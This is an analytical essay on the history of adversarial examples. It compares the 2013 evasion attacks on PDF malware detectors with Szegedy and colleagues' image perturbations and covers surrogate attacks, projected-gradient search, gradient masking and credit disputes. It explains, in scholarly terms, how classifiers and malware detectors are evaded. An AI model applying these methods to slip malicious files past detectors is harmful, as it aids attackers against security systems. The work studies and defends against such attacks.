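Demontis and colleagues offer the best evidence that the two groups had seen the same kind of transfer. They tested SVMs, neural networks and other classifiers on handwritten digits, Android malware and photographs of faces. In all three, transfer depended on how sensitive the target was to small changes, how closely the surrogate's gradients aligned with the target's, and how irregular the surrogate's loss was. An attacker tends to do better with a simpler surrogate, because its smoother loss is less likely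 to trap the search in a local optimum that the target does not share.

### Two meanings of "blind spots"

Both papers refer to "blind spots", but in different places. Biggio and colleagues meant the empty regions, far from the training examples, that a classifier labels legitimate. Szegedy and colleagues located them right beside almost every image, and described them as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an image would rarely hit.

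Natural inputs are rare in both kinds of region, but the same defence may not cover both. A detector that rejects anything far from its training examples can catch a file in an empty region. If it compares pixels, though, it may miss an image that differs from an ordinary photograph by two grey levels per pixel, because that image is still close to ordinary photographs.

Biggio and Roli trace the difference to the features a deep network learns. Their PDF detectors worked directly on keyword counts, so a small change to the counts was a small change to the classifier's input. A deep network computes its own features from the pixels, and two nearly identical images can have very different features. Tighter boundaries then fail, as they did against larger changes on the iCub robot. Biggio and Roli conclude that the fix must involve retraining or redesigning the deeper layers.

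This would make the finding about deep networks more than a repeat of the malware result in a new setting. But learned features cannot fully explain the finding, since one of the linear digit classifiers was about as easy to fool as the neural networks.

### What each paper adds

| | Biggio and colleagues | Szegedy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main inputs | PDF files, with one digit as an illustration | Digits and photographs |
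| Largest classifier | Network with one hidden layer | Network with about a billion weights |
| Attacker's knowledge | Perfect or limited | Not specified |
| Limits on the change | Distance; additions only for PDF files | Valid pixel values |
| Main measurement | Share of files missed at each budget | Average smallest change |
| Comparison with random changes | None | Gaussian noise |

The security paper gives better evidence about a practical threat because it specifies what an attacker knows and can change. It has no test with randomly added keywords, so it does not show how much of the evasion came from choosing the right ones. Biggio and Roli later described the paper's digit examples as attacks on nonlinear learning algorithms, but the target was a linear SVM.

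The deep-learning paper showed that the problem affected the most accurate image classifiers of its time. Its noise tests also showed that the direction of the change to an image mattered far more than its size. The paper did not consider how an attacker would obtain the network's gradient or get an altered image into a working system.

Both groups proposed adding attack inputs to the training data, but only Szegedy and colleagues tried it. They kept a pool of adversarial examples, continually replaced part of it with new ones, and mixed the pool with the original digits. A network with two layers of 100 units then had an error rate below 1.2% on ordinary test digits, compared with 1.6% using weight decay alone and about 1.3% using dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. They also altered the outputs of hidden layers to train the layers above, which seemed more useful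 than altering the images. These error rates are for unaltered digits, so they do not show whether the network became harder to attack.

### Did either group know of the other's work?

The reference lists show no sign of contact between the two groups. The evasion paper has 26 entries, mostly on attacks, defences and malware, and the adversarial examples paper has 13, mostly on neural networks and computer vision. The lists have no entry in common, and the papers cite different sources even for the handwritten digits that both used. The adversarial examples paper cites no work on attacking classifiers, neither the spam research nor the Cagliari group's.

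Missing citations are weak evidence that the two groups worked independently, since researchers can know of work they do not cite. The publication dates are stronger evidence for the security group, which could not have borrowed from a paper that appeared three months after its own. But the deep-learning group could have read about the evasion attack during those three months.

Goodfellow's 2012 email about Szegedy's work closes most of that gap, because it predates the evasion paper's publication. However, the email is not public, and Goodfellow does not describe its contents. Both groups used the phrase "blind spots", but this is weak grounds for suspicion because the phrase is ordinary English and they used it for different things.

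The two sides' accounts also agree. Goodfellow, a co-author of the adversarial examples paper, calls the discoveries concurrent and acknowledges that the evasion paper came out first. Biggio and Roli also describe the discovery as parallel. They would have had reason to point out any borrowing, because they complain at length that deep-learning researchers overlooked earlier security work.

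## Why did the two groups describe it so differently?

Most of the differences in wording come from the question each group began with. Biggio and colleagues wrote for the designer of a detector, who must choose a classifier and its settings before an attacker has tried to evade it. They wanted to show how quickly each candidate fails as the attacker gains knowledge and freedom. Szegedy and colleagues began with the problem that deep networks learn their computation automatically, so even the people who build them may be unable to interpret it. They presented adversarial examples as one of two "counter-intuitive properties" of such networks, alongside their finding about single units.

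The question each group was asking explains the wording better than the data does. The data could have influenced the wording, since malware writers want to escape detection and people who photograph buses do not. But both groups also altered handwritten digits, which nobody had a motive to disguise, and each kept its own vocabulary. Biggio and colleagues treated the digit 3 as malicious and the digit 7 as legitimate, and called the altered 3 an attack image. Szegedy and colleagues wrote about the same kind of digit in terms of distortion and generalization.

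### Methods borrowed from interpretability

The contrast between security and interpretation is less clear in the two groups' methods. The evasion attack drew on Golland's technique for showing doctors how a classifier distinguished the brains of patients from those of healthy people. Szegedy and colleagues cited *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (2010) by David Baehrens and colleagues, which used the gradient of a classifier's output to show which features of an input had most influenced the decision. They also cited earlier work by one of their co-authors, Dumitru Erhan, who had looked for the image that most strongly activates a chosen unit by following the gradient uphill from an arbitrary starting image. An adversarial search differs from Erhan's mainly in that it starts from a real photograph and penalizes movement away from it.

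The security group also used its attack to learn what the detector relied on. The attack most often added keywords such as /Linearized, /OpenAction, /Comment, /Root and /PageLayout. These occur mainly in legitimate files, but anyone can add them to a malicious one. Biggio and colleagues therefore questioned whether a detector could identify malicious PDFs from their structure alone.

This finding is about what a classifier has learned. Goodfellow later made a similar point about adversarial examples in general, comparing them to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading the questioner's body language. The PDF detector, too, often gave the right answer for the wrong reason. The security group presented this as a warning about using such detectors, but it could equally have opened a paper about interpretation.

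### What each group expected

Security researchers expected attackers to succeed. Biggio and colleagues wrote that the detector's error rate rose "as expected" when the attacker could add more keywords. They had to explain instead why the neural networks appeared to resist attack. Earlier that year, Šrndić and Laskov had likewise reported their detector's "surprising robustness".

These expectations reflect the usual assumption in machine learning that the examples a classifier is used on come from the same distribution as its training examples, and that each is drawn independently of the others. Biggio and colleagues rejected this assumption at the start of their paper because an adversary changes the data on purpose. Goodfellow explains that an attacker can violate it by submitting unusual inputs, or by finding one mistake and exploiting it repeatedly. Someone who expects such attacks has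 little reason to think that a low error rate on ordinary test data will protect a system.

Szegedy and colleagues had no such reason to distrust the test results. They expected a network that recognized new photographs well to give the same answer for two nearly identical ones, and they ended their paper by asking how it could fail to. Biggio and Roli were much less puzzled by errors in regions with little training data, which they called "a simple consequence" of assuming that the data will not change. Their explanation fits a strange PDF file far from any training example better than it fits the altered bus, which is very close to an ordinary photograph.

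Goodfellow also argues that until about 2013, image classifiers made so many mistakes on ordinary pictures that further mistakes on altered ones were of little interest, and that such failures became surprising only when classifiers approached human performance on some benchmarks. This is plausible for vision, but high accuracy cannot be the whole explanation. Šrndić and Laskov's PDF detector missed only about one malicious file in 870, and they still expected that an attacker might evade it.

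Photographs also make it easy to compare networks with human sight. Anyone can see that both pictures show the same bus, but people have no comparable intuition about two lists of keyword counts. Cosma Shalizi made the comparison explicitly in *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)*. He inferred that people and networks must represent images very differently, and suggested an experiment to find out what adversarial examples for humans would look like. Among philosophers, Buckner (2020) relates adversarial examples to the worry that discoveries made with deep networks may not count as scientific progress if people cannot understand how the networks work.

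The two groups also reacted differently to transfer. To the security group, a successful attack built on a surrogate model showed that a skilled attacker was a threat even with incomplete knowledge. Szegedy and colleagues found it most surprising that their images could fool a network trained on different examples.

### An adversary in name only

In the evasion paper, Biggio and colleagues describe an attacker who has aims, knowledge and constraints, and they call the attacker "she". Szegedy and colleagues never use the words "attack" or "security". In their paper, the researchers alter the images with an optimization algorithm, and only the adjective "adversarial" suggests an adversary.

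In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer, Adams, Goodfellow and colleagues confirm that much of the early research on small changes had "no security motivation attached". They also point out that the term "adversarial example" makes little sense unless it is clear who the adversary is. Goodfellow's later, broader definition fills that gap.

Szegedy and colleagues compared their method to hard-negative mining, a computer vision technique in which researchers find training examples that the model gets wrong, give them more emphasis, and retrain the model. Vision researchers were also already training networks on slightly deformed copies of their images. Szegedy and colleagues considered this inefficient because the copies of an image resemble one another and the way of making them doesn't change as the network learns. An optimizer could instead search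 for inputs that the current network gets wrong. In their closing discussion, Szegedy and colleagues call the results "adversarial negatives".

"Intriguing properties of neural networks" treats adversarial examples as useful training material. This explains why it evaluates the retrained network by its errors on ordinary digits, whereas a security researcher would have wanted to attack the network again.

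### What has to stay the same

Distance had a different purpose in each group's main experiment. A malicious PDF must still work after the attacker alters it, but the add-only rule already protected the malicious code, so distance measured the attacker's effort. An altered photograph of a bus must still look like a bus, and only the small size of the change kept it recognizable. Biggio and colleagues also mention spam, however, where limiting the number of altered words helps preserve the message.

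Gilmer and colleagues classify attackers by what they are free to submit:

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input with changes that nobody can detect | No convincing example found |
| A given input with any changes that preserve its content | An illegal stream of a boxing match, cropped to escape copyright detection |
| Any input that does not look suspicious | A disguise that gets a banned person past both a face-recognition camera and the guards |
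| Any input that carries the required content | Spam or working malware |
| Any input at all | A fake face that unlocks a stolen phone |

The PDF attack belongs in the fourth row, while the altered photographs are closest to the first. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system where undetectable changes were an attacker's only sensible option, and as of 2018 had not found one. Subtle changes may help an attacker avoid notice for longer, but if they don't fool the system, the attacker can usually make a larger change or start from a different input. For example, people watching the illegal boxing match will accept obvious cropping.

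They apply the same reasoning to a popular example, in which an attacker makes tiny changes to a stop sign so that self-driving cars ignore it. The attacker could instead put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works against any classifier. Designers have to plan for missing signs anyway, because some blow over in the wind.

Gilmer and colleagues also doubt that malware authors would limit themselves to small changes to a randomly chosen malicious file, especially when the size of those changes is measured using the defender's own features. They direct this objection at papers on defending malware detectors, and explicitly exempt some earlier security research from their critique. But the objection partly applies to the 2013 experiment too, since Biggio and colleagues started from existing malicious files and allowed at most 50 extra keywords.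 They varied this limit to simulate weaker and stronger attackers and did not present any one value as realistic. Their curves still do not cover an attacker who writes a new file from scratch.

### Sensitivity or security?

Biggio and Roli call the idea that "adversarial examples should be minimally perturbed" the main misconception about evasion attacks. They object to using the smallest change that alters the label to judge whether a system is secure, but they don't criticize Szegedy and colleagues for measuring it to learn how sensitive networks were. An attacker who can add 50 keywords has no reason to stop at the eighth just because the label has changed. They therefore recommend maximum-confidence attacks and security evaluation curves.

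Part of their case concerns averages. Suppose that detector A misses half of all malicious files once the attacker adds one keyword, and the other half only after 19. Detector B misses every file at exactly ten. The average smallest change is ten for both, but they suit different threats:

| Keywords the attacker can add | Files A misses | Files B misses |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 0% |
| 15 | 50% | 100% |

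This difference is visible in the curve but not in the average. But a curve drawn from the smallest changes would also show it, so the example gives no reason to aim for maximum confidence.

A better argument for maximum confidence is that an input that barely succeeds may fail against an unfamiliar target or a slightly different threshold. The threshold argument applies most directly to detectors. A network that recognizes ten digits returns the label with the highest score, although its operator could reject low-confidence answers. Goodfellow agrees that confidence matters for security. Between two models with the same number of errors, he prefers the one that is less confident when it is wrong.

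Biggio and Roli also cite experiments by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, who used high-confidence attacks to break several defences proposed against minimal changes. Their results are strong evidence that minimum-distance tests can make a system look safer than it is.

However, Biggio and Roli claim too much for their method when they write that a security evaluation curve "ensures" that performance will not fall by more than a certain amount. A curve shows only the damage that a particular search caused. In their group's first results for neural networks, for example, the networks looked robust until the attack included the mimicry term.

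The same problem affected later research on a much larger scale. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 proposed defences that proved weaker than their designers had reported, and note that measuring robustness exactly is NP-hard in general. They suggest checking for what they call hardness inversion, in which a defence appears to do better against a more powerful attacker. For instance, an attacker who can see the whole model should do at least as well as one who can only send it queries, because the first attacker could ignore the extra information. If the first attacker does worse in a test, the test has probably failed to find the best attack.

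### The case for small changes

Goodfellow defends small changes as a tool for basic research. He calls resisting them a "toy game" and "the drosophila of adversarial machine learning", after the fruit fly that geneticists study because it is convenient. People can't label every input an attacker might submit, but a small enough change to a labeled input leaves the correct label the same, so a computer can check the classifier's answer. Goodfellow would make the permitted change as large as possible without altering the correct label, to test more of the possible inputs.

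A classifier that fails this test has not learned the function its designers wanted. That is a good reason to study small changes, even if no one would ever attack the classifier this way.

By 2018 the usual form of the test was also closer to the evasion attack than to the search in *Intriguing properties*. According to Gilmer and colleagues, researchers typically looked for the change that most increased the classifier's loss within a fixed distance. Like Biggio and colleagues, they limited the size of the change, but many still justified the limit by saying that the attacker's changes had to be hard to notice. Gilmer and colleagues argue that mathematical distance is a poor guide to what people notice. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is barely visible, but it usually counts as a large change because so many pixel values differ.

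Goodfellow had hoped that a solution to the toy game would also work on inputs that are harder to label, but he admits that the outcome has been disappointing. The best defences at the time worked by training the model directly on the kind of change used in the test and did not protect against other kinds.

Gilmer and colleagues showed this with the leading defence for handwritten digits, which had withstood many attacks that changed each pixel by no more than 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they let an attacker change background pixels by any amount, but not the digit or a narrow border around it, the classifier got every image wrong. They also drew a line across each digit at a random angle. This attack needed no access to the model's weights or training data, and the classifier made a mistake after a median of six attempts.

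Failing the small-change test is therefore much more informative than passing it, because a failure is a real error, but a classifier may pass only because its designers trained it for that test.

Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors about how much ordinary mistakes matter for security. Gilmer and colleagues describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits ordinary inputs unchanged and hopes the classifier gets one wrong. Many defences against small changes increase the error rate on ordinary inputs, which makes this attack easier. Gilmer and colleagues conclude that researchers should assume such a defence makes a system less secure.

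Goodfellow argues that the number of possible errors usually matters less than how easily an attacker can find them, repeat them and use them against other models. His example is a fast gradient attack that produces one altered version of each image. These altered images are a tiny fraction of all possible inputs, but most undefended models misclassify them.

He would choose between models by estimating how often attackers will appear. In one comparison on ImageNet, a defended model made fewer errors overall than an undefended one only if at least 7.1% of the inputs were adversarial. This threshold came from a test with one attack and would be higher if a stronger attack caused the defended model to make more mistakes.

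## Did deep-learning researchers later rediscover what the security literature already held?

Biggio and Roli argue that from 2014 onwards, researchers studying deep networks kept "independently re-discovering" what security researchers had already known "to some extent". Their examples include attacks through surrogate classifiers and iterative attacks that use projected gradients. They add that a surrogate attack defeated distillation, a defence that hides the gradient from an attacker.

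A later result is a rediscovery only if it matches the earlier one and the later researchers reached it independently. Reference lists give some evidence about independence, although a citation doesn't prove that anyone read the paper closely.

### The citation trail

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy cited no work on evasion in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, which they posted fifteen months after the evasion paper appeared. Their 19 references include nothing on spam, malware or computer security, and their account of related work starts with Szegedy and colleagues.

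Yet one of their experiments closely resembled the Cagliari group's demonstration. They trained a linear classifier to tell 3s from 7s, then shifted every pixel by 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, in whichever direction most worsened the classifier's performance. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. Biggio and colleagues had not reported a success rate for their altered 3.

The same month, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, described images that people cannot recognize but that networks label with near certainty. They used an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies a set of images and keeps those that the network scores highest. On ImageNet categories, the median confidence was 88.1%. They discussed possible attacks on face-recognition cameras, image search and driverless cars, but cited no security research among their 32 references.

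Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune's explanation had a precedent in the 2013 evasion paper by Biggio and colleagues. A classifier divides the whole space of inputs among its classes, so the region it assigns to a class can extend far beyond the training examples. Nguyen and colleagues suggested that a model that also estimates p(x), the probability of the input itself, could lower its confidence when an image is improbable. Biggio and colleagues had already named the omission of p(x) as a reason their search could stray into empty regions, and had suggested penalizing blind spots. This match is at least as close as those Biggio and Roli discuss.

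Deep-learning researchers could also overlook older ideas from their own field. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy wrote that Nguyen and his co-authors had "re-popularized" the rubbish class, an established term for inputs that fit none of a classifier's categories.

*The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (November 2015) seems to be the first prominent paper on attacking deep networks to cite the evasion paper. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, mostly academic computer scientists, wrote it for a security conference. They cited the evasion paper as an example of attacks on systems that do not use deep learning, and credited only the deep-learning papers with the idea of following a network's gradient back to its input.

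They also discussed a related paper by Biggio, Fumera and Roli, noting that it "does not consider DNNs" (deep neural networks). This is accurate, but they did not mention that the evasion paper had attacked networks with one hidden layer. As an example of an attack at test time, they cited Biggio, Nelson and Laskov's 2012 paper, which is about poisoning training data. They knew of the security literature but do not seem to have used it much.

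Papernot and colleagues' attack picked two pixels at a time and turned them fully white. It favoured pairs that raised the score of the chosen wrong digit while lowering the combined score of the other nine. It succeeded 97.1% of the time and changed an average of 32 of the 784 pixels. Biggio and colleagues had used a similar step for keyword counts, in which the gradient selects one feature to change. Papernot and colleagues added a way to aim for any of several wrong labels. They expected that changing few features would make it easier to attack malware detectors. Biggio and colleagues had already attacked such detectors using PDF files.

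| Paper | Date | Cites the evasion paper? | Cites the adversarial examples paper? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Šrndić and Laskov | 2014 | Yes | No |
| *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* | December 2014 | No | Yes |
| *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* | December 2014 | No | Yes |
| Papernot and colleagues | November 2015 | Yes | Yes |
| Han and Rubinstein | 2017 | Yes | Yes |

The first row shows that each field initially neglected the other's work. However, Šrndić and Laskov may have had little chance to cite the adversarial examples paper, because researchers usually submit conference papers months before publication.

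### Attacks through a surrogate model

In 2013, Biggio and colleagues trained surrogates of the same type as their target, using labels from the target itself. A year later, Šrndić and Laskov took the method much further in their attack on PDFrate, an online detector of malicious PDF files. They classified attacks by whether the attacker knew the detector's features, its training data and its algorithm. Of the eight possible combinations, they tested the four in which the attacker knows the features.

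Knowing more than the features helped only a little. Using data the researchers had collected themselves and a different type of classifier from PDFrate's, the gradient attack came within about six percentage points of their best attack, which used knowledge of the features, the training data and the classifier. If PDFrate had flagged only files that scored above 50%, about three-quarters of the files altered by the gradient attack would have passed.

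The attack pushed every file well across the boundary of its RBF surrogate. The year before, Šrndić and Laskov had reported that an RBF detector was surprisingly robust. Biggio and Roli present the later result as a reversal of that view. The result does contradict the general idea that RBF classifiers resist evasion, but Šrndić and Laskov did not say they had changed their minds. Their 2014 paper doesn't cite the earlier detector, which used different features.

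Šrndić and Laskov argued that surrogates should work because many learning methods rely on the same general statistical properties of the data. Later that year, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy proposed a similar explanation for transfer, suggesting that neural networks learn roughly what a linear classifier would learn from the same examples. To test this, they built adversarial digits against a neural network and showed them to a linear classifier and an RBF network. When the linear classifier also made a mistake, it gave the same wrong label as the neural network 84.6% of the time. When the RBF network also made a mistake, the figure was 54.3%. These results support their explanation, though it does not account for all the shared errors.

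In 2015 Papernot and colleagues listed several kinds of attacker. One collects a "surrogate" dataset from the same source as the target's training data and trains a model on it. Another submits inputs to the target and observes its outputs. They wrote that most of the situations on their list had "yet to be researched". This may have been true of work on deep networks, but Biggio and colleagues had already combined these two approaches against other classifiers.

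In 2017, Papernot, Goodfellow and others published *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, in which they trained a surrogate on a target model's outputs for carefully chosen queries. Han and Rubinstein report that in one case the target misclassified over 80% of the adversarial inputs made with the surrogate. In related work, Papernot's group tested whether adversarial examples transferred within and between five kinds of model, including neural networks, SVMs and decision trees.

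Biggio and Roli are right that the basic method was already in the security literature. The claim that deep-learning researchers rediscovered it independently is harder to defend, because Papernot had cited the evasion paper in 2015, before the black-box attack was published. He may not have read its section on limited knowledge, but he had access to it. The later work also went beyond the 2013 paper, which had left the careful choice of surrogate data to future research and had not tested different types of model against one another.

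### Iterative attacks with projected gradients

The evasion attack of 2013 already took many short steps and projected the input back into the permitted region whenever it strayed outside. Deep-learning researchers first moved in the opposite direction, towards a single step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy altered an image x by

x′ = x + ε sign(∇J)

where J is the network's loss, its gradient is taken with respect to the image, and ε is the amount by which each pixel changes. They limited the max norm, the largest change to any one pixel. With ε = 0.25, this attack fooled one of their digit networks 89.4% of the time.

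When the score is nonlinear, a single gradient step can raise it instead of lowering it. Suppose a detector computes the score g = 1 − x₁x₂ and labels a file malicious if the score is above zero. The file starts at (0.5, −0.2), where the score is 1.1, and the attacker may change each feature by at most 1. The gradient is (0.2, −0.5), so a one-step attack lowers x₁ by 1 and raises x₂ by 1. This moves the file to (−0.5, 0.8), where the score is 1.4.

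An attacker who takes steps of 0.25 does better. The gradient changes after the first step, and the attacker then raises both features. The fifth step would take x₂ past its limit of 0.8, so the attacker moves it back to the limit. After six steps the file is at (1.5, 0.8), and its score is −0.2.

The rediscovery Biggio and Roli have in mind is *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2018), in which Madry and colleagues used iterated, projected gradient steps against deep networks. The search procedure is essentially the one in the evasion paper. But following a gradient and projecting back into a permitted region is a standard optimization method, so the similarity is a weak basis for a claim to priority. Biggio and colleagues themselves introduced gradient descent as one of several "well-known techniques" for their problem.

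What mattered more in the later work was the use of such attacks during training. The designer looks for weights w that minimize the loss after an attacker has done the most damage possible within a limit:

minimize over w: Σ max L(x + δ, y; w), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

For each training example x with label y, the attacker solves the inner problem by choosing δ, and the designer then adjusts the weights. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy had trained a network this way with their one-step attack, in part because the original search was too slow. The training reduced the network's errors on one-step adversarial digits from 89.4% to 17.9%.

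This idea also had an older version. For a linear classifier, no search is necessary. If each feature can change by at most ε, the worst change moves every feature by the full amount against the correct label, which reduces the classifier's margin for that label by

ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

Biggio and Roli describe a 2009 paper in which Xu, Caramanis and Mannor showed that training a linear SVM against the worst-case change to its inputs is equivalent to adding an ordinary penalty on the weights. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy derived the corresponding worst case for logistic regression, another linear classifier, and noted that it resembled such a penalty, but they did not cite the 2009 paper. Deep networks have no such simple formula for the worst case, so researchers had to approximate it with an attack.

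### Flat gradients and gradient masking

In 2013 Biggio and colleagues found that neural networks seemed to resist their attack because the output was nearly flat, and they overcame this with their mimicry term. The problem returned when researchers proposed defences that relied, intentionally or not, on gradient masking, which means making the gradient useless to an attacker.

Defensive distillation, which Papernot and others published in 2016, is the best-known case. The designer trains one network on plain labels, then trains a second to reproduce the first network's probabilities. During training, both networks divide their scores by a constant, called the temperature, before converting them to probabilities. The second network is then used without this division.

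Suppose there are two classes and the temperature is 20. During training, the correct class leads by 4 after the scores are divided by the temperature, which gives it a probability of 98.2%. The slope of the probability is 0.982 × 0.018, or about 0.018, so an attacker can still follow it. Without the division, the lead is 80, and the probability is so close to 1 that a computer at ordinary precision may round it to exactly 1, which makes the slope zero.

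Removing the division does not change which class has the higher score, so the boundary stays where it was, and any altered image that fooled the second network before will still fool it. The attacker loses only the signal used to find such images, and can recover it by dividing the scores by 20 again. An attacker who cannot see the scores can train a surrogate with a smoother output. Biggio and Roli note that surrogate attacks defeated distillation in this way.

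Papernot and colleagues had run into a version of this difficulty in their 2015 attack. They took gradients from the layer before the final probabilities because converting to probabilities produced "extreme derivative values" and made the results less accurate.

In both cases, a failed search made a classifier look secure. Biggio and colleagues corrected that impression in the same paper, but they explained it only as a comment on one experiment and did not warn that any defence might look secure for the same reason. Later researchers named the problem and made it a standard concern in testing defences.

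Better citation probably would not have prevented the mistake. Han and Rubinstein cited both literatures in 2017 and reported that distillation had proved ineffective, but the defence they proposed in the same paper, a kernel setting, also works by flattening the gradient.

### Why did the earlier work go unnoticed?

The evasion paper and the group's earlier poisoning paper both appeared at machine-learning conferences, which weakens venue as an explanation. Deep-learning researchers may have paid less attention to ECML PKDD, which published the evasion paper, than to other conferences, but the reference lists cannot show this.

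The two groups' different vocabulary may also have hidden the evasion paper, since a later search for "adversarial examples" could easily have missed it, but there is no record of such a search. Biggio and Roli complain that many papers on computer security treated 2014 as the start of the field. Vocabulary does not explain this, because people writing about computer security would have known what evasion meant.

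The late arXiv posting is a somewhat better supported explanation. The two deep-learning papers of December 2014 cite each other, which shows that the researchers picked up new preprints quickly. Five of the 19 references in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* and six of the 32 in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* are to arXiv. The evasion paper did not appear there until August 2017. Still, Papernot and colleagues cited it from the conference proceedings 21 months earlier, so anyone who looked for it could have found it.

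The strongest evidence concerns the rise of deep learning. Papernot and colleagues had found the security literature, but they set the Cagliari group's work apart as less relevant because it dealt with other kinds of classifier. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy had already objected to the assumption behind this distinction, pointing out that people often saw adversarial examples as a flaw of deep networks "even though linear classifiers have the same problem".

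The volume of new research probably made the gap harder to close. Biggio and Roli counted more than 150 arXiv papers on defences and related questions in about two years. Newcomers may have learned the history from recent papers, most of which traced the subject to Szegedy and colleagues. That would explain how an omission in 2014 persisted, but nobody seems to have tested this explanation by following the citations through those papers.

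## Who is credited with the discovery, and what is disputed?

There are at least four accounts of the history of adversarial examples. The first credits Christian Szegedy at Google with discovering them. The second says his group and the security group around Cagliari found them at about the same time. The third starts with spam filters in 2004 and says deep learning researchers came to the subject late. The fourth looks for earlier origins, some of them outside machine learning. These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because "the discovery" means something different in each.

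### Szegedy as the discoverer

The boldest version of this account comes from Scale AI, which introduced Szegedy in a one-line biography as the man who "discovered adversarial examples". In the interview that followed, he dated the discovery to 2011. The biography also says that he "invented BatchNorm", a training method he published with Sergey Ioffe, so it is not a reliable source on who else was involved.

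In 2024, ICLR named *Intriguing properties of neural networks* runner-up for its Test of Time award. The program chairs wrote that the paper "highlighted the issue" of small changes that fool neural networks and "helped spawn" research on attacks and defences. Neither phrase implies that the paper was the first to publish such an attack.

But the chairs mentioned no parallel work on adversarial examples. They did mention parallel work for the winning paper, which introduced the variational autoencoder, a type of network that learns to generate data. They noted that a paper by Rezende and colleagues, published at a different conference, "proposed a similar idea". They could have mentioned the evasion paper in the same way.

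### Goodfellow's timeline

Ian Goodfellow, one of Szegedy's co-authors, has credited the evasion paper in public since at least October 2016. In his Berkeley lecture that month, Goodfellow showed a timeline with four entries:

| Year | Work | Goodfellow's summary |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Dalvi and colleagues | "fool spam filter" |
| 2013 | Biggio and colleagues | "fool neural nets" |
| 2013 | Szegedy and colleagues | "fool ImageNet classifiers imperceptibly" |
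| 2014 | Goodfellow and colleagues | "cheap, closed form attack" |

In a timeline on one of his slides, Goodfellow credited the security group with fooling neural networks and Szegedy's group, more narrowly, with fooling image classifiers using changes that people cannot see. He showed the slide ten months before the evasion paper appeared on arXiv. Biggio and Roli had not yet published their complaint about the field's history, so he was not responding to it.

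The evasion paper had only a small place in the lecture, however. Goodfellow opened with a list of nine works he would discuss, which included one on malware but neither the evasion paper nor anything by Dalvi and colleagues. He used the same timeline the following year in a workshop talk. In the slides, *Adversarial Machine Learning for Security and Privacy*, Goodfellow (2017) cautions that the talk covers "the concepts, not the history or the inventors".

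Goodfellow states the second account most fully in his 2018 lecture notes. He calls the two groups' gradient attacks concurrent and says that Biggio and colleagues published first. He still credits Szegedy with the first observation of transfer, which Biggio and Roli dispute. He also says that deep-learning researchers "first started to pay attention" to such mistakes because of Szegedy's work. Citations support the claim about attention, since both of the deep-learning papers posted in December 2014 cite Szegedy and colleagues and neither cites the evasion paper.

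### Did the field begin in 2004?

Biggio and Roli call the 2014 start date the "primary misconception" about adversarial machine learning. They cite eleven papers, eight in computer security and three in computer vision, that they say "implicitly" accept it. They begin their own history with Dalvi and colleagues in 2004, followed by Lowd and Meek, and describe the altered spam in those studies as the first adversarial examples against linear classifiers.

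The evidence from the eleven papers is hard to judge because it is only implicit. A writer can reasonably begin a paper about deep networks with the first attack on one, without suggesting that nobody had fooled a spam filter before. The date is a mistake only if the writer applies it to the whole field. Two of the eleven papers, on defensive distillation and black-box attacks, are by Nicolas Papernot and others, and Papernot had cited the evasion paper in 2015.

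The field was active before 2014 and already had its present name. Biggio and colleagues cite a 2011 paper by Huang and colleagues called "Adversarial machine learning". It appeared at the AISec workshop, which had met every year since 2008.

Biggio and Roli credit Szegedy and colleagues with discovering adversarial examples against deep networks, and Goodfellow accepts that the evasion paper came out first. The two sides therefore agree on the main events of 2013 and disagree mostly about where the history should begin.

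### Older roots

Spammers were already evading filters before 2004, and Dalvi and colleagues were not the first to automate evasion that year. Slashdot's *Armoring Spam Against Anti-Spam Filters* (2004), posted on 4 February, describes a talk by John Graham-Cumming, the author of a spam filter called POPFile. He sent himself the same message 10,000 times, adding a fixed number of random words to each copy. When a copy got through, he used it to train an "evil" filter, which helped him find the best words to add.

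Dalvi and colleagues presented their paper in August of that year. They still have a good claim to the first formal analysis of the problem, because they worked out the best strategies for both the spammer and the filter. But Graham-Cumming's method was closer in one respect to the surrogate attacks of 2013, because he trained a second classifier on the decisions of the first, though he did not use a gradient.

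Spammers were also attacking software that reads images years before 2013. Around 2005 they began to put their messages inside pictures, which text filters could not read. When filter designers responded with character-recognition software, the spammers added random noise to the pictures. The noise was easy to see, and the spammers did not compute it to fool a particular classifier. Biggio and colleagues use this episode in their 2014 chapter to illustrate the arms race between spammers and filter designers.

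Biggio and Roli mention a still earlier case from 2002, in which Matsumoto and colleagues fooled fingerprint recognition systems with fake fingerprints made from plastic-like materials. This is a more distant precursor to adversarial examples, which make a classifier misread a pattern. A good fake fingerprint copies the pattern of a real finger, so the system matches the pattern correctly and fails only to detect that the finger is fake.

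The closest match outside machine learning is an attack on digital watermarks. A watermark is a faint pattern that the owner of an image adds to it so that software can later identify copies. An attacker wants to remove the pattern without spoiling the picture. Quiring, Arp and Rieck (2017), in *Fraternal Twins*, showed that this attacker and one who evades a classifier can be described by the same formula:

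minimize d(t), subject to f(x + t) = y

Here x is the image, t is the change, d(t) is the size of the change, and f is the classifier or the watermark detector. The required answer y is a wrong label for the classifier and "no watermark" for the detector. If d(t) is the L2 length, this is the problem Szegedy and colleagues set out to solve.

A tiny example shows how such an attack works. Suppose an image has four pixels, each with a brightness of 100, and the owner's secret pattern is (+1, −1, +1, −1). The owner adds twice the pattern, which gives (102, 98, 102, 98). To check for the watermark, the detector multiplies each pixel by the matching entry in the pattern and adds up the results:

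102 − 98 + 102 − 98 = 8

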